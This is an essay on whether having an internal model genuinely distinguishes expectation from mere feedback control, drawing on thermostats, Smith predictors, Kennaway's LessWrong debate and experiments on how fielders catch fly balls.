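# Genuine Expectation and Mere Control: Whether Having an Internal Model Is a Real Difference

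## What is the difference between expecting something and merely reacting to it?

An internal model is a set of states and processes inside a system that stand in for parts of the world and their relations, and that the system uses to predict what will happen. Engineers build such models into some machines, and neuroscientists look for them in brains. Philosophers disagree about whether one can define an internal model without referring to an observer who describes the system. Expectation matters to this dispute because expecting an event, in the ordinary sense, seems to require something inside the system that is about something that has not happened yet. Many systems apparently regulate conditions well without containing anything like this.

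Suppose two houses are both kept at about 20 degrees. In one, a thermostat switches on a heater when the temperature falls below 20. In the other, a woman hears at four in the afternoon that frost is coming and lights the fire, though her room is still at 20. You might not be able to tell the houses apart from a record of their temperatures that night. The difference seems to lie in what set off the heating. The heater came on because the room had already become too cold, while the woman lit the fire because of cold that had not yet arrived and might never arrive. Since tonight's frost cannot cause anything this afternoon, the cause must be something already present, namely the forecast and whatever it changed in her.

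### The parts of a control system

Both the thermostat and the woman are controllers (engineers also say regulators), systems whose outputs keep some quantity within a wanted range. A controller's target value is called its set point, here 20 degrees. In feedback control, the output depends on the measured gap between the quantity and its set point. If r is the set point and y is the current temperature, the gap is e = r − y, so a room at 17 degrees gives e = 3. The simplest thermostat turns the heater fully on or off depending on e. A better one supplies heat in proportion to e, which reduces the swings above and below the target. Neither rule includes a term for future conditions, even a minute ahead.

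Control can also work without feedback. A boiler on a timer runs for the same hour every morning, however cold or warm the house is. The woman uses control both with and without feedback. She lights the fire because of the forecast, and later in the evening she may add a log because she feels cold.

A controller may also have an internal state, which is whatever it carries from one moment to the next that affects what it does. Suppose the thermostat turns the heater on at 19.5 degrees and off at 20.5. At exactly 20 the heater may be on or off, depending on which threshold the room crossed last, so the device carries a trace of its own past. It is tempting to take any such trace for a small model. Hutson (2021), in *Representation in Dynamical Systems*, comes close to this when he argues that robust adaptive behaviour requires a system to predict as well as to react to the here and now. Prediction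 needs access to states that are not immediately available, and he thinks that only representation can supply it. But he adds in an aside that Randy Beer, who studies agents as dynamical systems, accepts the need for internal state in anything more than purely reactive and still does not equate internal state with representation. The thermostat favours Beer's caution. Its trace of the past affects what the heater does next, yet no part of the device uses that trace to work out what the room will do. (Some people hold that the device's whole design embodies a model of the room, and others that no trace of one is there.)

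A set point differs from an expectation, although the world can fail to match either one. If the thermostat is set to 20 and the room is at 17, the gap of 3 degrees does not make the thermostat mistaken. The woman has the same target, but she also expects a frost, so she can fail to keep the room warm or be wrong about the weather, and either can happen without the other. If cloud moves in and the night stays mild, she was wrong about the frost, even if she lets the fire die down and the room stays at 20. If the frost comes and her wood is damp, she was right about the frost, but the room is cold. The thermostat can also let the room get cold, and one might even call it wrong about the present if a lamp beside the sensor raises the reading, but it is much harder to say what would count as its being wrong about the night.

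### Three senses of "expectation"

In statistics, an expectation is an average weighted by probability. If a forecaster gives a 30 per cent chance of −6 degrees and a 70 per cent chance of +2, the expected temperature is 0.3 × (−6) + 0.7 × 2 = −0.4 degrees, which is neither of the forecast temperatures. This value follows from the temperatures and their probabilities, whether or not anyone has it in mind.

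Psychologists and neuroscientists use "expectation" for something inside a creature, though not always for the same thing. In *The origins of time*, a review of how infants' brains respond to the timing of events, Rambosson, Benis and colleagues (2025) object that researchers often use "prediction", "expectation" and "anticipation" interchangeably. They reserve "anticipation" for a state of readiness directed at an expected outcome. Their examples include an electrical signal, recorded in infants of four months and older, that builds up between a cue sound and the picture that follows it. In everyday usage, readiness need not involve an expectation, so a boiler on a timer also readies the house for a cold morning.

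Rambosson and colleagues define "expectation" as a representation, shaped by past experience, that encodes the most likely outcomes. This is close to the sense that matters for the woman and her fire, a belief about the future that can turn out false. One experiment in their review illustrates what evidence for such a state might look like. The experimenters presented six-month-old infants with a sound that regularly went with a picture, and used near-infrared light to measure activity in the occipital cortex, the region at the back of the brain that handles vision. When they unexpectedly left the picture out, the region responded much as it did to the picture itself. It did not respond this way when the sound had predicted no picture. So something in the infants' brains corresponded to a picture that was not there. This does not show that the infants had a belief, since a learned link running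 straight from sound to visual cortex might produce the same activity. Rambosson and colleagues leave open how far early responses of this general sort reflect specialised predictive mechanisms.

An engineering paper, *An Expanded Framework for Situation Control*, takes a similar division from neuroscience. "Expectation" covers information about where and when an event will occur, and "anticipation" covers the effect of a prediction on present behaviour. The paper adds "prospection", the ability to experience a future event beforehand by simulating it. The woman expects frost tonight, she anticipates it by lighting the fire, and if she pictures burst pipes, she is also using prospection. An observer in the street sees only the smoke from her fire. Since observers can see preparation but not belief, someone can always propose that a creature was prepared for an event without having any belief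 about it.

### Mechanism on both sides

The thermostat and the woman are both physical mechanisms, so being mechanical does not distinguish them. Sound reached her ears, her brain changed, her muscles moved, and she lit a fire. A heating computer that fetches the forecast, calculates how much warmth the house will lose by midnight, and starts the boiler at four is like the woman in the respect at issue, even though it is a machine. A man who throws on a log whenever he shivers is acting like the thermostat while he does so.

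So the distinction between expecting and reacting does not match the one between people and devices. Much of the argument is over whether it is a difference in how mechanisms are organised or in how observers describe them.

### What the question runs together

To ask whether having an internal model is "a real difference" is to ask at least three things.

One question about inner organisation is whether the woman and the thermostat have different parts that do different jobs. Intervening on them gives some evidence. If we change the forecast but keep the room the same, the woman behaves differently while the thermostat carries on as before. This shows that her behaviour depends on the forecast, but not yet that she has a model, because somebody could have drilled her to light the fire at the word "frost" without her knowing what frost does to a house.

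If the organisation does differ, the difference may be one of kind or of degree, and people mean various things by "kind". They may mean a sharp boundary, with every case on one side or the other, as every whole number is odd or even. They may mean a new causal role, in which an inner state does a job that nothing in the simpler system does. The woman's state, for example, is about tonight, guides her this afternoon, and is still there tomorrow for her to check against what happened. Or they may mean a different essence, a nature that makes a thing what it is, as having 79 protons makes an atom gold. In that sense, having a model would be what makes something a mind at all.

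A new causal role and a sharp boundary can each occur without the other. Forelimbs became wings by small steps, and perhaps no animal was the first to fly, yet flying is a new thing for a limb to do. The law draws a sharp line at an eighteenth birthday, though nothing in the body changes that night. An argument that controllers differ only by degrees therefore counts against a sharp boundary, but not against a new causal role. A claim about essence needs separate support, since a new part with a new job may exist in something that nobody would call a mind.

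The remaining question is whether the difference lies in the system or in our description of it. An observer can often predict a device by treating it as though it had beliefs and goals, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls taking the intentional stance, but successful prediction does not settle what is inside the device. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) distinguishes *being* a model from *having* one. Its example is the Watt governor, a device that holds a steam engine to a steady speed. An external observer can regard the governor as being a model of its environment, but the governor does not have a model that it uses to perform inference. The paper reserves "having" for systems such as brains, when scientists model them as implementing a generative model (a probabilistic account of how hidden causes produce observations) and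 as drawing inferences by reducing their prediction errors. This distinction is useful, but it still depends on an observer. If a brain has a model because scientists model it as having one, a sceptic will ask why they cannot do the same for the governor.

People often treat an answer to one of these questions as an answer to another. A difference can be a matter of degree without being only a way of talking, though many people infer the second from the first. Baldness comes in degrees, but whether the hairs are there doesn't depend on what anyone says about them. Similarly, being able to describe the thermostat as expecting cold doesn't show that it works in the same way as the woman.

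### What a system is and how best to explain it

In *Anti-Representationalism and the Dynamical Stance*, the philosopher Anthony Chemero (2000) makes a related distinction about representations, inner states that stand for something else. He divides the denial of representations into two theses. The ontological thesis, which he later called metaphysical, is that cognitive systems contain no representations. The epistemological thesis is that the best explanations of cognition do not need to mention representations, whether or not cognitive systems contain them. Chemero gives reasons to think the ontological thesis is false and holds that the epistemological thesis might turn out to be true.

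The Watt governor controls the speed of a steam engine. The engine turns a spindle with two weighted arms hanging from it. As the engine speeds up, the arms swing outward and close the steam valve, which slows the engine. The angle of the arms, θ, and the engine speed, ω, depend on each other, so a pair of linked equations describes the system. The philosopher Tim van Gelder, who made the example famous, concluded that nothing in it represents anything. Chemero disagrees, according to the research blog post *Chemero 2009 chapter 4 dynamical stance* (2011), which summarises a chapter of his later book. He defines representation by function, and on that definition θ does represent ω. But he thinks saying so adds nothing, because the equations come first and already describe what the governor would do under other conditions. In his view, scientists may as well leave representation out and adopt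 what he calls the dynamical stance. He thinks this is worth doing only if there is a large class of such models and they include the best explanations of cognition.

According to the blog post, a definition of representation that includes the governor is so broad that it begins to lose its explanatory value. The governor's arm angle tracks roughly the current speed of the engine. If that is enough for representation, then having representations cannot separate expecting from reacting, and an internal model has to involve something more.

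A reader of the post raised a harder case for the dynamical stance, a scanner joined to a printer. Equations could relate every copy to its original without mentioning the image file stored in between, but they would leave out how the machine works. Another reader replied that Chemero would agree, because he grants that it would be appropriate to describe a computer program doing the governor's job in terms of representations. The woman looks more like the scanner than the governor, because hours pass between the forecast and the frost, and something in her has to last through them. Somebody could still write equations for her, with the forecast as one of the variables. Chemero's distinction then leaves open whether some state of hers stands for the frost, and whether mentioning that state explains anything that the equations leave out.

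Chemero sees a serious difficulty for his own side. Scientists can use theories that posit representations to decide which experiment to run next, but they tend to build a dynamical model only after someone has found the behaviour. He compares this to the dispute over atoms in physics. Ernst Mach wanted to stay with observable phenomena and lost, in Chemero's account because the theory of atoms could guide experiments. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* proposes a rule based on the same idea: scientists may suppose that a system has a model if doing so yields testable predictions they would not otherwise have made. This rule is sensible for deciding what to investigate, but a false supposition can also yield such predictions, so the rule bears more directly on explanation than on what the system contains.

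This question interests people largely because of what they think depends on the answer. The same paper suggests that having a model may bear on imagination, voluntary action, thinking about what might have been, and perhaps the difference between conscious and unconscious perception. Ordinary judgements also depend on it. If the woman hears the forecast, goes out for the evening and lets the pipes freeze, her neighbours may call her careless, because she knew what was coming and could have acted on it. They would not blame a thermostat that failed the same night, but would simply have it repaired.

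## When does a controller contain a model?

In 2009 Richard Kennaway, who had built a simulated walking robot out of simple controllers, posted an essay on the forum LessWrong titled *Without models*. He argued that a device can hold a quantity steady without containing a model of what it controls, and without measuring or predicting whatever disturbs it. He thought almost everyone assumes the opposite when they first meet control systems. He agreed that a controller can use models and predictions, but denied that it has to. Conant and Ashby (1970), however, had claimed to prove that the simplest fully successful regulators do need models. Kennaway's readers replied at length, and much of the argument was about what it takes for a device to contain a model.

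Kennaway defined a model in terms of a device's signals, the quantities that one part passes to another. A controller contains a model if some of its signals relate to each other as the corresponding properties of the world do, and somebody designed them to. By this definition, a flight simulator contains a model, because its figures for speed, height and engine power change together much as they would in a real aircraft. A thermostat does not contain one. Its designer has to know that the heating should come on when the room is too cold and that the heater is powerful enough for the house. The thermostat contains neither piece of knowledge, only a switch that closes at one temperature and opens at another.

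Cruise controls often use a proportional rule, output = c × (set point − measured speed). Kennaway doesn't count c as a model of the engine, even though the engineer chose it with the engine in mind, because suiting a thing is different from modelling it. A hammer suits nails but is not a model of one. He also points out that on a steep enough descent the car gains speed whatever the throttle does, while the cruise control goes on multiplying the gap by c. The engineer's prediction that the device would hold the speed was then wrong, but in Kennaway's view the device itself made no prediction.

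The six-legged version of Kennaway's simulated robot contains 44 proportional controllers. It walks over uneven ground to particles of food and stays upright in a simulated wind it cannot sense. Its program contains the dimensions of the robot's own limbs, which Kennaway counts as a model of its geometry, but nothing about the terrain ahead. Even so, he found that people who watched it walk round the side of a hill thought it had planned the route. Although this is a simulation by the person making the argument, one case is enough to show that such behaviour is possible without a model of the ground.

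### Devices with a model inside

Nobody in the argument denied that some controllers contain models. In the textbooks Kennaway cited, the diagram of such a controller has one box for the process under control and another box, inside the controller, labeled "model". The model turns inputs into outputs in nearly the same way as the process does.

A shower with a long pipe is hard to set because the water takes some seconds to arrive from the tap, and people turn the tap too far while they wait. The Smith predictor, which the engineer Otto Smith devised in the 1950s, handles such delays by simulating the process both with and without the delay. The control rule acts on the simulation without the delay, so it responds immediately to the predicted effect of its commands. The device also uses any difference between the delayed simulation and the real measurement as a correction. One reader pointed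 out, and Kennaway agreed, that in Kennaway's terms the device as a whole has a model but the control rule inside it has none.

In model reference adaptive control, the controller simulates how the process ought to respond. If an aircraft is supposed to settle on a new heading in four seconds, the controller calculates that ideal response, compares it with the real one, and changes its own settings to shrink the gap. This model is closer to a set point than to an expectation, because when the aircraft responds too slowly, the controller corrects the aircraft's response rather than the model.

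Other adaptive controllers estimate how the process really behaves. Kennaway later discussed bursting, a fault that engineers have observed in such controllers. While control is good, the process hardly varies, so it provides little information for improving the estimates. Some of them drift, at first with no visible effect, until they are so inaccurate that control fails and the process starts to swing. The swings provide new information, the estimates improve, and control returns until the estimates drift again. Some estimates can therefore be wrong for a while even though the process is behaving as it should. This is some evidence that estimation and control are separate functions in these machines, unlike in a thermostat.

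The Kalman filter estimates a quantity that instruments measure badly, and a separate control rule can then act on the estimate. At each step, the filter uses a model to predict the current value, takes a measurement, and averages the two, giving more weight to the less uncertain one. Suppose it predicts 18 degrees with a variance (a measure of uncertainty) of 1, and a thermometer with a variance of 3 reads 20. The measurement gets a weight of 1 / (1 + 3) = 0.25, so the new estimate is 18 + 0.25 × (20 − 18) = 18.5 degrees. An ordinary thermostat with the same reading would act on 20 degrees.

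### A heater with a delay

The problem of delay is simple enough to work through by hand. Let T(k) be the temperature of a room at step k, and let u(k) be the controller's command at that step, in degrees of warming, with negative numbers for cooling. The room loses no heat by itself, and each command waits two steps before it acts, so

T(k+1) = T(k) + u(k−2).

The target is 20, the room starts at 18, and no commands are waiting.

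A reactive controller uses the rule u(k) = 20 − T(k). The room starts at 18 degrees, so the controller commands 2 degrees of warming at step 0. None of that heat has arrived by step 1 or step 2, so it commands another 2 degrees at each. The first 2 degrees arrive at step 3 and bring the room to 20. The controller then stops commanding heat, but 4 more degrees are already on the way.

A different controller keeps its last two commands in memory and adds them to the current temperature:

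F(k) = T(k) + u(k−1) + u(k−2).

This is the temperature the room will have two steps later, once both waiting commands have acted. The controller then commands the difference between 20 and this sum, u(k) = 20 − F(k). At step 0 the sum is 18, so the controller commands a rise of 2 degrees. At step 1 the room is still at 18, but the sum is 20, so the controller commands no change.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
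|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive controller, command | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 | −4 | −2 | 2 | 6 |
| Reactive controller, temperature | 18 | 18 | 18 | 20 | 22 | 24 | 24 | 22 | 18 | 14 |
| Forecasting controller, command | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Forecasting controller, temperature | 18 | 18 | 18 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

With the reactive controller, the swings in room temperature keep growing. The temperature falls to 12 at step 10 and climbs to 34 by step 14. With the forecasting controller, it reaches 20 at step 3 and stays there.

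It is natural to say that the forecasting controller expects the warmth that it has already ordered. But if we put the definition of F into the rule, we get

u(k) = 20 − T(k) − u(k−1) − u(k−2).

The forecast is no longer visible. The controller subtracts three numbers, two of them stored in memory, from 20. Someone who found this rule by trial and error might never suspect that it had anything to do with the future.

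Kennaway could not dismiss this as an odd case, because the forecasting controller is a Smith predictor, which both sides took as a clear example of a controller with a model. A Smith predictor simulates the room with and without the delay and adds the difference to the measured temperature. In this room, the difference is exactly the two commands still waiting, so the result is F. The Smith predictor therefore follows a rule here that can be stated without referring to a model.

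One reader asked Kennaway whether a controller with no separate part expressing some relationship in the world lacks even an implicit model, if it is mathematically equivalent to a controller that has one. For many standard control problems, the reader pointed out, a fixed linear rule does exactly as well as a controller that explicitly calculates probabilities, and either could take over from the other halfway through without loss. Kennaway had already written in his essay that, for devices like these, "implicit" means the same as "not". The reader conceded, in support of Kennaway's view, that the same linear rule can be the best one for several different problems, so nobody can infer its implicit assumptions about disturbances without first deciding how the target will move and how heavily to weigh each error. The implicit model then seems to belong to the rule together with a problem that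 somebody has chosen for it.

Besides obeying the equation, a controller might need a part that holds the sum F for that sum to count as a forecast. An engineer could build the controller so that one component stores F and another subtracts F from 20. A second engineer could start from 20 and subtract the temperature and the two old commands one at a time. A third could feed four electric currents into a single junction, so that no signal anywhere equals T plus the old commands. All three devices obey the same equation. By Kennaway's definition the first contains a model, because it has a signal that relates to its other signals as the room's future temperature relates to its present temperature and the warmth on the way. It is less clear what his definition implies for the other two, because it doesn't settle whether a forecast needs a separate signal. Their command always equals 20 − F,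 so anyone who knows the target can work out the forecast from the command.

A participant in a later discussion suggested looking for a part of the system whose state correlates more closely with the future than with the present. This test is too broad. The stored F passes it, but so do the command in the other two devices and the switch on a boiler timer, which comes on at five in the morning and correlates with a warm kitchen at six.

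It may matter more what the device does with the sum. Suppose that a draught now takes 1 degree from the room at every step. The sum F takes no account of it. The room settles at 17, where the controller orders 1 degree at each step to replace the degree lost. With 1 degree in each of the two waiting commands, F comes to 19, and two steps later the room is still at 17. The forecast, if it is one, is wrong by 2 degrees every time, and no part of the device registers this. An engineer could add a part that stores each value of F, compares it with the temperature two steps later, and uses the shortfall to allow for the draught. The room would then return to 20. In that device, F would be doing something that we normally ask of a forecast, since another part would check it against what happened. Even so, the improved controller has an equation in which nobody would see a forecast:

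u(k) = 20 − T(k) − u(k−1) − u(k−2) − 1.5 × [T(k) − T(k−2) − u(k−3) − u(k−4)].

The bracket contains the size of the earlier error, but this appears in the equation only as a few more stored numbers. The equation is the same whether or not the device makes a forecast, so anything that makes the sum a forecast must lie in how the device produces its command.

### The argument over Kennaway's definition

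Some readers thought that Kennaway had defined "model" too narrowly. One of them proposed that a controller has a model of its environment if and only if there is mutual information between the two. Mutual information measures how much learning one thing reduces our uncertainty about another. It is written I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the uncertainty about X in bits and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once we know Y. If a room is equally likely to be at any of eight temperatures, the uncertainty is 3 bits. A thermometer reading that narrows these to two equally likely temperatures leaves 1 bit, so it has supplied 2 bits. By this standard, a thermostat has a model of the room if we count its sensor as part of it, because knowing the sensor's state reduces our uncertainty about the room.

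Kennaway replied that a thermometer carries the same information and controls nothing. He was willing to call the bend of the metal strip in a thermostat a model of the temperature, though a trivial one with a single variable. But he said the thermostat's operation is explained by the rule that turns the heater on below one temperature and off above another, and that this rule is not a model of anything. The thermometer does show that I(X;Y) is not enough to explain control. But the rule only works because the strip bends with the temperature, so tracking is also part of the explanation. Nor does the reply refute the proposed definition, since a model, such as a road map, need not control anything.

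Two of Kennaway's own examples give better reasons to reject the definition. In one, a thermostat turns the heating on at 20 degrees and off at 21, and a candle near it keeps it 5 degrees warmer than the rest of the room. The thermostat's temperature then moves between 20 and 21 while the room's moves between 15 and 16. The sensor is now wrong by 5 degrees, but the mutual information is as high as before, because anyone who knows about the candle can still work out the room's temperature from the sensor. Mutual information doesn't measure this error, which makes it a poor basis for defining a model and a worse one for explaining expectation, because an expectation can turn out wrong.

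The other example is a computer task in which a person uses a mouse to keep a drifting mark beside a fixed one. The drifting mark's position is the sum of the mouse's position and a disturbance that the player cannot see. When Kennaway tried it, the correlation between the mouse and the disturbance was −0.987. He reports that the correlation between the mouse and the visible mark is close to zero. The mouse's position carries a lot of information about the disturbance because the player is cancelling it out. Under the reader's definition, a good controller of any design would acquire a model of its disturbances just by resisting them.

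The same reader did have a good point about prediction. A computer model of an aircraft is only hardware with its switches in a certain position, and the engineer using it makes the prediction. So something can be a model without predicting anything itself. I think we can answer this by asking who uses the model, though Kennaway did not put it like that. An engineer uses the aircraft model, and a visitor might use a thermostat's sensor to find out how warm the room is. When we ask whether a controller has a model, we are asking whether the controller uses one of its own parts in that way.

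Kennaway's answer was weaker when the reader asked him for a definition of a model as exact as that of mutual information. He pointed to isomorphism, a one-to-one match between two structures. The reader objected that this would exclude imperfect models, which nearly all models are. The objection seems right, and Kennaway said in a later discussion that he had no concise formula to hand.

Vladimir Nesov, another participant, doubted that there was a fact to argue about. In his view, any property you find in a system is in your interpretation of it. Even a rock is a model of the universe under the right interpretation, though a useless one. He accepted that "model" could be given a narrower meaning that excludes rocks, but he wanted Kennaway to say what that meaning was. The essay's definition didn't satisfy him because it relied on the word "corresponding", which he also found vague. A thermometer's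 state corresponds to the temperature, so he thought even a thermostat seemed to meet the definition.

A reader who sided with Kennaway answered that a competent engineer can look inside a device and tell whether it is running a model of its surroundings. The reader compared this with telling whether a machine has random access memory, and said philosophers could blur that term too. Kennaway himself appealed to how people use the word "model". He searched a related blog for it, got 523 hits, and looked at the first ten and a few others. Apart from one mention of a role model, they all used the word for something similar in structure to another thing, used especially to predict how that thing will behave. He said that people stretched the word beyond this only when somebody showed them a simple device that worked without a model.

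The appeal to engineers answers the rock example. If an engineer removes the simulation from a Smith predictor, control gets worse in a way other engineers could have predicted, and a rock has nothing comparable to remove. The appeal works less well for the delayed heater. Two engineers could agree about every wire in that controller and still disagree about whether it forecasts the temperature, because they disagree about which arrangements of wires count as forecasting. Kennaway's search doesn't settle their disagreement, since the uses he found were mostly clear cases. Nesov was right that Kennaway needed to give a sharper definition, though he was wrong if he meant that any interpretation is as good as any other.

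Other readers accepted that the designer has the model but argued that the device still works by means of it. Swift (2009), in *What Is a Model?*, wrote that a control system "to a large degree" is its designers' model of the thing it controls, and that evolution takes the designer's place in living things. This doesn't fit well with Swift's own definition, on which a model presents the information that its user needs, because the owner of a thermostat doesn't consult it to learn how heaters warm rooms. A more careful version of the objection compared the device to a person who blindly follows good instructions. Such a person succeeds because of someone else's reasoning, and apparently so does the thermostat. Another reader observed that an engineer has to tune even a simple industrial controller before it is useful, and concluded that every control system has a model, which in these cases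 is in the engineer's head and is used during installation.

Kennaway had never denied that designers have models. His reply was that the finished device screens off the reasoning behind it. If you know exactly how a thermostat is built, then knowing what its designer was thinking tells you nothing more about what it will do:

P(behaviour | mechanism, history) = P(behaviour | mechanism).

Kennaway argued that a thermostat assembled by chance would heat a room as well as an identical one that someone had designed. Similarly, he said natural selection explains why mammals can regulate their body temperature, but to find out how they do it, you have to examine a mammal. His critic answered that most possible controllers are useless, and that someone's reasoning, or a process that does a similar job, explains why the ones we meet tend to work. Kennaway agreed. A third reader remarked that the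 two did not disagree about anything that happens when a person designs a thermostat and sets it running.

This seems to me the best of Kennaway's replies, as long as we use it only to show that a model in the designer's head need not also be in the device. It doesn't show that the device has no model of its own. A printed map screens off its surveyor in the same way, since once you have the map, the surveyor's thoughts make no difference to where you end up by following it. It is still a map because of how its lines are arranged. The delayed heater stores its last two commands because somebody understood the delay. Kennaway's argument gives us a good reason to ignore that person and examine the heater, but people who do so can still disagree about whether it contains a forecast.

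## Can a system act ahead of events without predicting them?

The delayed heater allowed for warmth that had not yet arrived, but two engineers could disagree about whether it made a forecast. A definition from the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen might settle such cases. In *Anticipatory Systems* (1985), he defined an anticipatory system as one containing "a predictive model of itself and/or its environment", which lets it change now according to what the model predicts for later. *The other side of the coin*, a paper on anticipation and causation, calls this the best-known definition of anticipation.

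Rosen needed the model because a future event cannot cause a present change, but a prediction of it can, as with the woman and the frost. *Robert Rosen's anticipatory systems* explains that such anticipation does not violate causality. But Rosen's definition covers only systems that act early because of a prediction, so it excludes any system that gets its timing right in some other way. Fielders, bacteria and coupled oscillators are possible examples of such excluded systems.

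### Running to catch a ball

A baseball fielder starts to run while the ball is still climbing and usually reaches it as it comes down. The natural explanation is that he predicts where it will land. *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is* describes Saxberg's version of this idea, in which the fielder sees the ball's initial speed and direction, uses them in an inner simulation of its flight, and runs to the predicted landing place. In 1968 Seville Chapman proposed a way to catch the ball without predicting where it will land.

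Suppose that the ball leaves the bat at the fielder's eye height, with upward speed u and horizontal speed v, and ignore air drag. After t seconds its height is y = ut − gt²/2, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. It is back at eye height at time T = 2u/g, so we can also write the height as y = (gt/2)(T − t). If the fielder is standing at the landing point, the horizontal distance between him and the ball is v(T − t). The tangent of the ball's elevation angle α is its height divided by this distance:

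tan α = (gt/2)(T − t) / [v(T − t)] = gt/(2v).

Aguado and López-Moliner (2025) derive the same result in *The predictive outfielder*. Since g and v are constant, the tangent grows by the same amount every second for a fielder in the right place, but not for one in the wrong place. For example, a ball with v = 20 and u = 19.6 metres per second lands 80 metres away after 4 seconds.

| Fielder's distance from the bat | tan α at 1 s | at 2 s | at 3 s |
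|---|---|---|---|
| 70 m (the ball will pass overhead) | 0.294 | 0.653 | 1.470 |
| 80 m (the landing point) | 0.245 | 0.490 | 0.735 |
| 90 m (the ball will fall short) | 0.210 | 0.392 | 0.490 |

The fielder can therefore back away when the growth speeds up and run in when it slows down. If he keeps the growth steady, he will meet the ball. At the end of the flight the ball's height above his eyes shrinks to zero, but the tangent has been growing and is well above zero. Height divided by distance can stay above zero only if the distance also shrinks to zero. The fielder who starts at 90 metres does this by running in at a constant 2.5 metres per second. He doesn't need to know g, v, the landing point or the time of landing.

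Psychologists call this optical acceleration cancellation because the fielder uses feedback control to hold the acceleration of tan α at zero. The acceleration does correlate with the future, since a positive value means that the ball is going over the fielder's head. But such a correlation was not enough to count as prediction for the boiler timer, and it is not enough here. If you stopped the fielder halfway and asked him where the ball would land, the rule would give him a direction but not a location.

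Peter McLeod and Zoltan Dienes (1996), in *Do fielders know where to go to catch the ball or only how to get there?*, filmed skilled fielders running for balls that a machine fired from 45 metres away. The fielders ran at speeds that kept the acceleration of the tangent of their angle of gaze to the ball close to zero. They ran through the catching place just as the ball got there, although someone who knew the place could have arrived early and waited. *Base on balls for the Chapman strategy* explains that McLeod and Dienes estimated the ball's path from measurements such as distance and flight time, allowing for air resistance, rather than tracking it continuously.

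A fielder who predicts might also choose to arrive just in time, so film of ordinary catches cannot show whether fielders predict. Fink, Foo and Warren (2009), in *Catching fly balls in virtual reality*, used virtual balls with flight paths that no bat could produce. Eight varsity baseball players and four varsity softball players wore headsets and chased the balls in a space 40 feet square. Some balls came down in a straight line instead of a curve, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *Brown study uses virtual reality to challenge popular baseball lore* (2010).

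The ball in the table shows why this helps. Suppose it drops in a straight line from its highest point to the usual place in the usual 2 seconds. Its height and its distance from the landing point shrink in proportion, so for a fielder at that point the tangent stays at 0.490. A fielder who has already worked out where the ball will land should stand still, but one who is keeping the tangent growing will run forward, away from the right place. Brown University (2010) reported that the players in the experiment ran to cancel the optical acceleration. Their movements also counted against a rival rule, that fielders run so that the ball's image appears to travel in a straight line.

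In *How soccer players head the ball*, McLeod, Reed and colleagues (2008) altered a virtual football in a similar way. About one reaction time after the change, the players adjusted their speed and brought the growth of the angle back towards its earlier pattern. McLeod and colleagues thought that players must remember that pattern and expect it to continue. Holding a rate steady does require some trace of what the rate was. But on this account, the players expect the ball to look a certain way from where they are, which is much less than expecting it to come down in a certain place.

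### Fielders under the wrong gravity

The altered balls are hard on a fielder who calculates the landing point once and then trusts the answer. A fielder who revises his prediction all the way through the flight would respond to them too. Aguado and López-Moliner propose a model of this second sort, which estimates the remaining flight time as

2sγ̇ / (gθ cos γ),

where s is the ball's diameter, γ its elevation angle, γ̇ the rate at which that angle changes, and θ the angle that the ball takes up in the fielder's view. Under normal gravity, they say, this model and the optical rule give paths that are nearly indistinguishable. They therefore see no conflict with the results of Fink and colleagues.

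To separate the two explanations, the researchers varied gravity in virtual reality. Participants ran after a football that started 40 metres away and landed 3 metres from where they had been standing. Gravity was normal, 10 per cent stronger or 10 per cent weaker. The ball vanished after 90 per cent of its flight, and participants got no feedback on their performance. Under stronger gravity they moved away from the ball, whereas the optical rule predicted that they would move towards it. People would move this way if they overestimated the time left. In the model that fitted their paths best, Earth's gravity had a weight of 0.192 and the simulated gravity 0.808. When the simulated gravity is 10.8 metres per second squared, the weighted average is 10.6, which makes the estimate of the remaining time nearly 2 per cent too long.

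The sample was small (11 people after one exclusion), and the predictive model had an extra parameter, the weight on Earth's gravity, but the optical rule still fell short when given more freedom. The direction of the errors is the most interesting result because it suggests that these people were partly wrong about gravity, which the optical rule doesn't include. Aguado and López-Moliner still lean towards treating gravity as a constraint that describes the environment, and allow that the visual system may not represent it. A lifetime on Earth could tune a person's running to 9.8 metres per second squared without the brain storing that number, much as an engineer picks the constant in a cruise control to suit the car.

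Fielders find it harder to do without prediction when they can't see the ball. In the 1954 World Series, Willie Mays turned his back on a long fly ball, ran to the fence and caught it over his shoulder. Brown University's account says that fielders rarely do this and that luck may have helped him. *Catching What We Can't See* gave people the simpler task of using a computer mouse to catch a simulated fly ball whose gravity could change in flight. They made the timing errors expected of people who assume Earth's gravity. *Filling gaps in visual motion for target capture* concludes that people relied mostly on prediction when the ball was hidden, and on a mixture of prediction and feedback when they could see it. Judging whether a ball can be reached at all may be another exception to the optical rule. In *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach*, Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017) tried to extend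 the rule to such judgements and found that people were not basing them on it.

### When a model recommends the rule

Belousov, Neumann and colleagues (2016), in *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies*, argue that the two sides have less to disagree about than they think. They worked out the best policy for a catcher who sees the ball imperfectly and reacts with a delay. When the catcher has enough time to keep watching the ball, the best policy looks like the rules psychologists had described. When the flight is short or the catcher reacts slowly, it becomes predictive. How predictive it should be also depends on how unpredictable the motion is compared with the noise in what the catcher sees.

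This explains why a rule such as Chapman's would be useful, but it doesn't show that the fielder has a model, since Belousov and colleagues did the modelling. Their catcher needs a model to work out the policy, but a real fielder could get the policy from evolution and practice without one. The switching between strategies is better evidence of a model. A fielder who changes strategy to suit each new combination of flight time and visibility either has something that works out what the situation requires or has acquired a further rule for choosing between rules. The second explanation becomes less plausible as the number of combinations grows, though nobody has shown at what point it fails.

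In *If it looks like online control, it is probably model-based control*, Straub and Rothkopf (2024) simulated people walking to intercept a target. A reactive walker chose each action from its current observation alone, while a model-based walker used a belief that it updated with a model. With little noise and no delay, either could reproduce the other's average path. They then added delays of 100 or 200 milliseconds and plausible amounts of noise. The model-based walker still succeeded in at least three-quarters of its attempts under every setting, but the reactive walker began to fail with slight increases in noise. Straub and Rothkopf take this as a sign that people use some internal model, but say it is not proof. The comparison was also somewhat uneven, because the reactive walker had no memory and the model-based walker had a correct model of its own delay. A controller that remembers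 a few past commands, like the delayed heater, would fall somewhere between them.

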